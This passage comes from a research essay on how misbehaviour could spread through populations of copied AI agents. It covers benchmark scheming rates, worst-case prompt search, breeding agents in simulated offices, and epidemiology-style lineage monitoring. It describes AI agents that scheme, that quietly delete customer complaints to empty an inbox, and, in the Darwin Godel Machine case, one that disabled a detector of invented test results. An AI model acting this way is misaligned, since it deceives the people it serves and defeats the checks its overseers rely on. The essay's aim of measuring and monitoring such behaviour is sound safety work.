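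With none of these factors present, the models schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rates much more, to 74–81% for the four models with published figures. Hints and monitoring affected the models differently, as these rates for two of them show.

| Set-up | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal, no hint | 74% | 76% |
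| Light hint | 71% | 63% |
| Light hint, agent told that its actions are monitored | 76% | 69% |
| Detailed hint | 98% | 69% |

The result about goals suggests that if the inbox agent's notes include a line about staying in use, that line could matter more than a manager's deadline.

The rates are too high to apply to ordinary use. The designers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a version with a goal and a light hint, which raises all the rates and may exaggerate the effect of the goal. The judge's validation is also weak. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. This is possible only if it flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people labelled as not scheming. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can identify a run without scheming.

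In the three sweeps with clear effects, the same change affected different models differently, so a tester cannot assume that results from one model hold for the next. Repeating the sweep for each new model adds work, since the vendor of an inbox agent may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Three ways to weight the variants

A sweep produces a rate for each variant, and the tester needs weights to combine them into one estimate of risk. If variant i has weight wᵢ, the estimate is

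R = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose we test 100 variants of an inbox agent and find that ten delete complaints on half of all busy afternoons, while the other 90 never do. Those ten variants make up only 0.1% of the agents in use, but they have a relative fitness of 2.

| Weight | Meaning | Estimated deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| By number | every variant in the sweep counts equally | 5% |
| By use | each variant counts according to its current share of agents | 0.05% |
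| By expected successors | each variant counts according to its predicted share after ten generations | 25% |

Giving every variant equal weight is the easiest method, but the result then depends on which variants the tester lists. Adding 900 harmless variants to a list of 100 would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.5% without changing anything in the deployment. Jones and colleagues weighted their generated system prompts equally when they forecast how many would make a model prefer a misaligned answer.

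Weighting by use gives the best estimate of the current rate if the vendor can see how its customers configure their agents, but it can miss a variant that is about to spread. Weighting by expected successors accounts for that spread, but it depends on relative fitness, which the sweep may not have measured. If the bad variants had a relative fitness of 0.9 instead of 2, the estimate after ten generations would be about 0.02%. A report could give all three figures, because a large gap between the use-weighted and successor-weighted estimates would give a developer reason to measure fitness.

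A sweep can supply part of this information with little extra work. For each variant, the tester can record what might make managers copy it, such as its running cost and how empty it leaves the inbox. Comparing these with its deletion rate gives an early estimate of the covariance in the Price equation. In the simulated market that charged agents for each token, a tester who had noticed that wordier agents got more sums right could have predicted the fall in accuracy.

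### What if every agent runs on the same weights?

There is a strong case against testing variants one by one. Agents that share weights differ only in their context, meaning the instructions, notes, tool results and messages from other agents that the model reads. A bad line in an agent's notes can only bring out behaviour that the weights would already produce in that context. If a tester finds the context that makes misbehaviour most likely, the rate of misbehaviour there is an upper limit for the whole population.

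Write p(W, c) for the chance that a model with weights W misbehaves in context c, and qᵢ for the share of agents whose context is cᵢ. Then

Σ qᵢ · p(W, cᵢ) ≤ max p(W, c)

where the maximum is over all possible contexts. If the maximum is 0.1%, a developer can ignore fitness, heredity and the number of generations.

This reasoning is correct, and it applies well to a vendor whose customers all use one closed model. Prompts, skill files and notes all reach the model as context, so inheritance through them cannot break the ceiling. (The ceiling is weaker for long tasks if p is the chance of misbehaving in a single step. A maximum of 0.01% per step would still allow a rate of 9.5% over 1,000 steps.)

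#### Automated search gives a lower bound

In practice, the maximum is very hard to find, and several teams have automated the search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to search for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, similarly trains agents to write realistic prompts that lead a model to a specified behaviour. It then calculates a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often and how strongly the model's answers meet a written description of that behaviour.

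If a search finds a prompt that makes the inbox agent delete complaints 5% of the time, the agent's deletion rate in the worst context is at least 5%. If the search finds nothing, there may be no such context, or the search may have missed it. A search can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but it can't rule out the risk, because that requires an upper bound on the worst-case rate.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives some idea of how much a search can miss. Its investigator agent examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could chat with the model, study data and use tools that look inside the model, but it identified the goal only 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. If a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has such a goal, and the combined search never raises a false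 alarm, finding nothing would lower the suspicion only to about 6%.

Searching over prompts can still find many behaviours that ordinary tests miss. In *WeirdChat* (July 2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues published more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. They searched in two ways, by evolving prompts towards a behaviour and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. They then sampled many answers to each kind of prompt to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers and others in nearly all of them.

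These rates measure how likely the behaviour is on prompts that a search picked out, so they do not indicate how often ordinary users would see it. The search also covered only answers to a single user message, which rules out contexts like the crowded message board in the Hugging Face incident.

#### The ceiling is often too high to be useful

If the search covers every possible context, the maximum rate of many behaviours is probably close to 100%. In *SchemeArena*, a detailed hint made o1 scheme in 98% of scenarios. An upper bound of 98% applies to every population of agents that runs on o1, but it does not help a developer decide whether any of them is safe.

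The developer could limit the search to contexts that agents are likely to meet. This would give a lower and more useful ceiling, but the developer would then have to predict which contexts copying and rewriting will produce. If the inbox agents' notes become a little blunter every week, a context that looked unrealistic in January could be common by June. The developer therefore still has to predict how variants will change, but only well enough to know which contexts agents can reach, not how many agents will reach them.

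#### Changing the weights removes the ceiling

The ceiling also applies to only one set of weights. Fine-tuned models, merged models, and models trained on another model's outputs all have different weights, so each needs its own search. A vendor with one closed model can repeat the search for every release, but nobody is likely to repeat it for thousands of modified versions of an open-weight model.

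Even versions with the same training data can differ. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the part of the network added for fine-tuning and in the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

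BERT is tiny by current standards, and the task had nothing to do with misbehaviour. Still, the experiment shows why a tester should not assume that two fine-tuned copies with the same test score will behave alike elsewhere. If customers chose between the copies for some other reason, they could end up with any of these accuracies with no change in the standard test score.

### Breeding agents in a closed test

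A tester can let selection produce the variants instead of listing them. The tester might start with 100 inbox agents in a simulated office and score them on how well they do their work. The tester would then copy the best agents and have a language model rewrite some of the copies' instructions and notes. After each generation, the tester measures how often the agents delete complaints. With ten tasks per agent and 20 generations, this takes 20,000 runs, about an eighth as many as the full sweep.

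The main advantage of selection over a sweep of prompts and scaffolds is that nobody has to think of the bad combination in advance. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* experiment, a coding agent produced a version that disabled the detector for invented test results after only two modifications. A designer listing scaffolds for a sweep would probably not have included one like that.

The result depends heavily on the rule for choosing which agents to copy. A tester who had bred agents in the simulated market that fined wrong answers would have been badly wrong about the market that charged for tokens. For the inbox agent, the tester could run three populations, one selected for the emptiest inbox, one for the lowest cost and one for the fewest repeated customer complaints. The test would also need a neutral population, as the market experiment had.

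The purpose of breeding depends on what the selection rule rewards. If the rule rewards misbehaviour itself, the test is another way to search for the worst context, like the method in WeirdChat that evolved prompts towards a behaviour. If it rewards what customers want, the test shows whether misbehaviour rises as a side effect, which is closer to the argument about populations. The rule can also reward safety, as in an experiment by Rosser and Foerster, cited by Gringras, in which an evolutionary search over multi-agent scaffolds improved safety by 79.4%.

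How far a tester can trust the judge depends on what the search rewards. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of their self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They had to revise the instructions over several rounds, with people checking the results. When the rule rewards only ordinary work, agents gain nothing by fooling the judge that looks for misbehaviour, although they may still learn to fool whatever scores their work.

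A closed test is also too small to produce very rare variants. If one copy in ten million picks up a bad line spontaneously, as in the earlier example, the 2,000 copies in this test have about a 0.02% chance of including one. The tester could have the language model rewrite the notes more drastically, but this might also produce variants that would never arise in use.

A small population may be more useful for measuring the fitness of a bad variant that a sweep has already found. Suppose ten of the 100 agents start with the line about empty inboxes and 40 have it after three generations. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six, so the relative fitness per generation is the cube root of six, or about 1.8. With so few agents, chance could explain part of the rise, so the tester would need to repeat the competition several times. But even a rough estimate would help the tester weight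 variants by their expected successors instead of only by use.

The accuracy of that figure depends on how closely the simulated managers match real ones in deciding which agents to copy. A tester could ask a few hundred real managers to choose between pairs of inbox agents and base the simulated managers' rule on their choices. But in practice, managers may copy whichever agent a colleague recommends or the vendor lists first, and may never check the folder of deleted mail.

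## How well would monitoring deployed agent lineages work?

Lineage monitoring records which inbox agents managers copy, so it can measure fitness directly, whereas a closed test has to imitate the managers' choices. Monitoring's main weakness is that it can't find a bad variant until the variant is in use. No developer appears to have published such records for deployed agents, so the best guide to how well monitoring would work is the tracking of virus variants, which uses the same mathematics.

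### What a lineage record would contain

| Field | Example for one inbox agent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | agent 48,213 | tells agents apart |
| Parent | agent 31,077 | groups agents by descent |
| Inherited material | model version, instructions, notes | defines the variant |
| Start and stop | 3 March to 24 March | gives the length of a generation and the number of agents in use |
| Successors | 2 | gives fitness |
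| Sampled behaviour | no complaints deleted in 20 tasks | links the variant to misbehaviour |

Ordinary activity logs usually don't record an agent's parent, meaning the earlier agent it was derived from. A vendor needs this record to tell an inherited habit from one that the agent picked up from a shared file or a software update. Some agents will need two parents listed, because a manager may create a new agent from one agent's instructions and another's notes.

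The vendor also has to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose a firm opens a new session every morning and carries over the notes from the previous one. If each session counts as an agent, this set-up will seem to leave a successor every day, even though nobody chose to copy it. Counting set-ups avoids this, but it gives a firm with ten emails a day the same weight as one with ten thousand. A vendor would probably want to count set-ups when estimating fitness, and tasks when estimating how much harm the agents are doing now.

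### Reading fitness from a slope

By the odds rule, each generation multiplies a variant's odds by its relative fitness r. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(odds after t generations) = ln(starting odds) + t · ln r

The vendor can plot a variant's log-odds over time and calculate its relative fitness from the slope.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 inbox agents includes 30 with the line about empty inboxes, and a new sample of the same size three generations later includes 240. The odds have risen about 8.2-fold, so the variant's relative fitness per generation is about 2.0, the cube root of 8.2. Allowing for chance in the two samples, it is probably between 1.8 and 2.3. If the second sample had included only 40 such agents, the estimate would be 1.1, with a range from 0.94 to 1.29, and the vendor could not yet be confident that the variant was spreading.

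Epidemiologists extend this method to many variants at once. They pick one variant as a reference and give every other variant v a growth advantage λᵥ, which is its growth rate minus that of the reference. If fᵥ(t) is the share of variant v at time t, then

fᵥ(t) = fᵥ(0) · e^(λᵥt) / Σᵤ fᵤ(0) · e^(λᵤt)

where the sum is over all the variants. If time is in generations, λᵥ is the same as ln r. Fitting this equation to counts of each variant is called multinomial logistic regression. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* gives a more general version, in which the advantages can change over time.

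### How well this works for viruses

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested the method on coronavirus variants in eight countries during 2022. For two dates in each month, they reconstructed the data available at the time and forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. In the United States, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 13.1 points if they had assumed that the latest shares would not change. The median error was 0.7 points, so most forecasts were close and a few were far off.

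Forecasts tended to be worst for new variants. Estimates of a new variant's advantage often changed sharply during its first one to three weeks, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The method needs little data. Abousamra and colleagues found that 1,000 virus sequences a week were enough for forecasts of this length, and 200 were nearly as good. South Africa typically had only 173 sequences from the previous 30 days, yet its average error was 7.0 points, close to that of the United States, which collected about two million sequences that year. Measuring a small share precisely takes more data. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* calculates that estimating a share of 1% to within half a percentage point takes 1,521 samples. A vendor that sampled 10,000 agents per generation would have enough data by either standard.

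#### Variants that spread without an advantage

A variant can become common without any advantage. In the summer of 2020, a coronavirus variant called 20E (EU1) emerged in Spain and became dominant in parts of Europe. *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe* found no evidence that it was more transmissible. Infections were rising in Spain, and holidaymakers carried the variant to other countries hundreds of times. This is a founder effect, in which a variant becomes common because of where it started. Similarly, if a large consultancy installed its own inbox agent template for all its clients, the template's share would rise steeply even if no manager preferred it.

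van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants*, describe a false alarm of a similar kind. A variant called R.1 spread quickly in Japan, and a detailed model of the Japanese epidemic gave it a 33% advantage. By early January 2021 that model could confidently rule out an advantage of zero. But R.1 failed to spread in most other countries, and its share in Japan began to fall in mid-March. It may simply have started in a community with a severe outbreak. A second model, which combined data from many countries, found no general advantage.

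A vendor could make the same check by testing whether a variant becomes more common within many unrelated firms. The check would be weaker if those firms all followed the same online recommendation, because their choices would no longer be independent.

#### Uneven sampling

Uneven sampling distorts the slope only if the unevenness changes over time. If carriers are always twice as likely as other agents to be sampled, their measured odds are always twice the true odds, but the slope is correct. But suppose a newspaper reports on deleted complaints, and the vendor responds by checking agents whose customers have complained. If this makes carriers five times as likely to be sampled, their measured odds immediately rise fivefold, which looks like more than two generations of doubling even though nothing has spread.

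van Dorp and colleagues give the example of laboratories that sequence samples from people who had contact with a known case. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, provide a way to include such biases when deciding how many samples to collect. For agents, the simplest protection is to keep a random sample separate from any investigation of complaints.

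Picking out variants because they are rising also creates false alarms. If a vendor tracks 1,000 variants with no advantage, a standard statistical test will still classify about 25 of them as growing. The simplest of the three methods that van Dorp and colleagues tried gave significant results for most variants in most countries, probably because they had chosen variants that were already rising. A vendor can reduce this problem by re-estimating the slope from later samples, as a tester would rerun the worst variants in a sweep.

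#### What the slope leaves out

A variant's fitness depends on what it competes with. The coronavirus variant Beta seemed to have an advantage early on, but its estimated advantage shrank over the next two months, perhaps because Delta was spreading. A bad inbox agent could stop spreading because the vendor released a better template, and its measured fitness would fall without any change in the agent. *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data* also points out that the usual regression assumes a fixed advantage.

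The slope measures the fitness of the whole variant, so it does not show which part of the set-up managers like. If managers copy the notes to get the invoice method and the line about empty inboxes comes with it, the slope will be the same as if they wanted the deletions. To tell these cases apart, the vendor would need some agents that have the invoice method without the line.

### How much warning would it give?

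A sample of 10,000 agents has a 95% chance of including at least one carrier when the variant's share is 3 in 10,000. If the vendor wants to know before the variant reaches 10%, the warning time in generations is

T = ln[(0.1/0.9) / (0.0003/0.9997)] / ln r

The odds have to rise about 370-fold, which takes 8.5 doublings. A sample of a million agents could find the variant at a frequency 100 times lower, 3 in a million, but this adds fewer than seven generations of warning because a factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings. The table gives the warning time for different generation lengths.

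| Relative fitness | Agents sampled | Generations | If agents copy hourly | If daily | If weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.5 | 8.5 hours | 8.5 days | 2 months |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 15 hours | 15 days | 3.5 months |
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 62 | 2.6 days | 2 months | 14 months |
| 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 110 | 4.6 days | 3.6 months | 2 years |

Generation length matters far more than sample size. If managers copy set-ups once a week, staff have weeks to investigate even with the smaller sample. But if agents copy themselves every hour, a variant that doubles every hour could appear in a sample in the evening and pass 10% of the population before staff arrive the next morning. Automatic analysis would then help more than a larger sample.

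The vendor would use some of the warning time to work out what the sample means, because three carriers in 10,000 agents could be harmless. If carriers had a relative fitness of 2, the vendor would expect to find 24 of them three generations later, enough to estimate their fitness at between about 1.3 and 3. By then, 5.5 generations of warning would remain.

The vendor also has to recognise the variant as bad, and if nobody knows that the line in the notes matters, it has to judge by the agents' behaviour. Carriers in the earlier example misbehaved in 10% of their tasks, so checking one task per agent would reliably reveal misbehaviour only once carriers made up 0.3% of agents. That leaves about five generations instead of 8.5. Checking 20 tasks per agent would expose 88% of the carriers in the sample and regain about three generations.

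Checking more tasks also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one task in a thousand would flag about 200 in this sample of 200,000 tasks, while three carriers would delete about six complaints. Records of descent could help separate the real deletions from the errors, because random errors should be scattered across many lineages. Six flags from three agents with the same parent would stand out, though they could also be false alarms if the judge was misreading something harmless that the three had inherited.

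Data on viruses suggest that reporting delays matter too. van Dorp and colleagues found that the British data showed the Alpha variant's advantage by mid-November 2020, well before deaths doubled in January 2021. But they dated each sample by when a patient gave it rather than when a laboratory reported the sequence, so an analyst working at the time would have seen the advantage later. The delay could be much shorter for agents, since a vendor's logs can arrive within seconds.

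### What exists in 2025 and 2026

Several systems record part of what lineage monitoring would need.

| System | Status | Descent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for agents | mostly proposals | yes, where the deployer can see the copying | past incidents |
| Model pages on Hugging Face | in use | yes, if the uploader names the parent | no |
| Developers' monitoring | in use | not in published figures | single events |
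| Incident databases | in use | no | single events |
| EU rules for advanced models | in force | not required | required, with a choice of methods |

#### Identifiers and registries

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would show which agents took part in an interaction. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out how such identifiers could record descent. Each instance of a system, roughly one chat session, would get its own ID with links to its ancestors and descendants. If a user continued a conversation in two ways from the same point, each branch would get a new ID linked to the original. A fine-tuned system would also get a new ID, linked to the system it came from.

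Links between agents and the sub-agents they create were proposed for investigations rather than population statistics. In one scenario, an agent creates many sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the links back to the agent and its user. But a deployer that kept such links for every agent could also use them to count successors.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by copying text from one session into another by hand. This is a serious gap for inbox agents, because managers who copy a competitor's prompt will usually do it by hand. A deployer could look for similar text in different sessions, but they warn that this is more invasive and may suit only high-stakes uses. They recommend limited experiments with IDs instead of requiring them everywhere.

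Later proposals develop parts of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also suggests linking sub-agents to the original agent, and *AgentHub* (2025) outlines a registry in which each entry would list the other agents and services an agent depends on. That list would show what an agent uses, but not necessarily what it descends from. EU law provides for a register of certain high-risk AI systems, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it records that a system exists and who provides it. The register would not need separate entries for copies of the same system.

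The word "lineage" can mislead in this literature because it doesn't always mean a record of which agents descend from which. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it for a tamper-evident log of what an agent has done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the history of a decision that passes through several agents, including the source of the instruction at each step. The second kind of record could still help detect contagion, since it would show whether an agent got an instruction from its user or from a document it had read.

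#### The family tree of open models

The largest published study of descent covers models, not running agents. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and drew family trees using the parent-model field on the site's model pages. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again.

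Laufer and colleagues also measured how often a trait changed between parent and child. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the listed task in 23%. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, and the lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. On average, two models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

If child models differed from their parent only at random, they would usually resemble the parent more than each other. The most likely reason they instead resemble each other more is that developers who adapt a model tend to make similar changes. Such changes count as transmission in the Price equation, but a monitor that tracked only trait frequencies could mistake their effect for selection.

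These traits come from the descriptions on the model pages, so the study does not show whether a tendency to misbehave passes from parent to child. It also includes only the parents that uploaders reported. The fine-tuning analysis found 191,072 links between parent and child, so only about one model in ten had a recorded fine-tuning parent. The others may be original models, products of other methods or undocumented descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which used descent to predict model performance, had to put some models with incomplete histories in the same category as original ones.

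The documentation also gets thinner over the generations. On average, a parent's description was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the descendants' descriptions contained wording that marks them as automatically generated. To add behaviour to the family tree, a safety researcher would have to test the models directly. Testing a random sample of parents and children would be feasible and would measure how heritable misbehaviour is in open models.

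#### Monitoring by developers

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of its agents' internal coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered the most serious type of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. If OpenAI monitored 20 million sessions and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of the most serious behaviour below about one in seven million sessions. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but this is little evidence that it would catch cases employees did not notice.

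For lineage monitoring, a total like this omits the most important information, the trend. About a thousand alerts over five months could mean a steady 200 a month, or 32 in the first month and a doubling each month to 512 in the fifth. The published total does not show which happened, or whether the agents involved shared a prompt or notes. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which found seven severe runs, likewise counted events without tracing descent. Either developer may have more detailed internal records.

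Incident databases include only harms that somebody noticed and reported. They rarely show how many agents were running without trouble, so a rise in reports could simply mean that more people use agents. Chan and colleagues suggest linking incidents to a system's ID, and perhaps to individual long-running instances. If records also linked ancestors to descendants, an investigator could check whether incidents cluster in one family.

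#### Monitoring after release in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is set to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit them to monitor a model's capabilities, propensities and effects after release. Developers that also run products built on the model must monitor it within those products.

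The code leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. Its examples include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving logging. It lists identifying models as one possible way to make groups of agents safer. But it does not require a record of which agent came from which, so a developer could meet the commitment by collecting records of individual events.

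Developers also have to update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If managers copied set-ups weekly, a variant with a relative fitness of 2 could go from 3 in 10,000 agents to nearly all of them between updates. The code requires an earlier update if a model's propensities or its use in products change materially. A change in the mix of customers' prompts might count, but a developer would need something like lineage monitoring to notice it.

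The lead drafters assumed that these rules would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, so most firms that write prompts for agents or adapt an open-weight model would fall outside them. According to the code's preamble, information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows it matters. This applies to lineages too, because if a vendor wipes an agent's notes when the agent stops running, nobody can later find out what its successors inherited.

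### Where the records would have gaps

Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring because anyone can run them without a vendor. Suppose a fifth of all inbox agents run this way and a bad variant takes over all of them. If agents with the variant misbehave in 10% of tasks, the rate across all inbox agents is at least 2%, but a vendor that samples only its own agents could see a rate near zero. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that would automatically issue IDs to people who run their own agents, like the one that issues security certificates to websites. They leave the practical details to later work, and people with something to hide would have little reason to use the service voluntarily.

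Private notes are hard to track even on a vendor's own servers. The vendor could store a digital fingerprint of each agent's notes without keeping the text, but an ordinary fingerprint changes completely when an agent rewrites one word. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works addressed where stored information came from. Most of those described fixed logs. According to the survey, the least studied problem is how to preserve this history when an agent condenses its memory.

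Epidemiologists can often reconstruct a virus's descent from its genome without knowing who infected whom. Copied prompts can be traced in a similar way, because two managers are unlikely to write the same odd paragraph independently. Shared text is weaker evidence of copying in notes that agents write themselves, because agents running on the same model may produce nearly identical lines without any contact, just as related models on Hugging Face often change in the same way.

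Behaviour that spreads between lineages can make the fitness estimate badly wrong. Suppose a large population of inbox agents stays the same size, and the number that delete complaints rises from 100 to 200 in one generation. Judging by that growth alone, one would estimate their relative fitness at 2. But if records of descent show that the 100 carriers left only 110 successors, and the other 90 new carriers picked up the habit from a shared folder, the true relative fitness is 1.1. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the share of agents taking part rose steeply within hours without any selection.

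A warning based on the slope would still be useful in such a case, because the habit really is spreading. The vendor would need the records of descent to find out how it is spreading and forecast what happens next. Contagion through one shared folder may stop once every agent with access has read it, while selection could continue across the whole population.

#### Privacy and competing companies

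Lineage records could reveal a lot about the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues point out that times and activities can identify a user even if the ID contains no name, and that hackers or governments could obtain the database linking IDs to accounts. Outsiders could also use a lasting ID to follow an agent between services, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites.

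In the warning-time calculation, a sample a hundred times larger adds less than seven generations of warning at a relative fitness of 2, so a vendor has little reason to inspect every agent's notes. It could inspect a random 10,000 agents and, for each of the rest, keep only a random identifier, its parent and a date. Even those records could show that one firm had copied another's set-up, which both might prefer to keep secret.

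No company can see the whole population. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. A vendor's own numbering is local, so the vendor can't trace a variant after a manager copies its prompt to another vendor's agent. The first vendor may record the variant as dying out while it spreads elsewhere.

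Suppose ten vendors each sample 1,000 of their own agents, and 3 in 10,000 agents at every vendor carry the bad lineage. Each vendor has a 26% chance of finding any carriers. Two or three vendors will probably find one, and each could easily dismiss it as a fluke. If they pooled their results, they would have the same warning as a single vendor with 10,000 samples, and could check whether the lineage was rising in several places at once.

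To pool their data, vendors would need a shared way to name variants. Coronavirus researchers had one because laboratories around the world sent sequences to a common database that labelled them by lineage. Vendors could share counts of each variant without sharing customers' notes, but they would first have to agree on when two differently worded sets of notes belong to the same variant.
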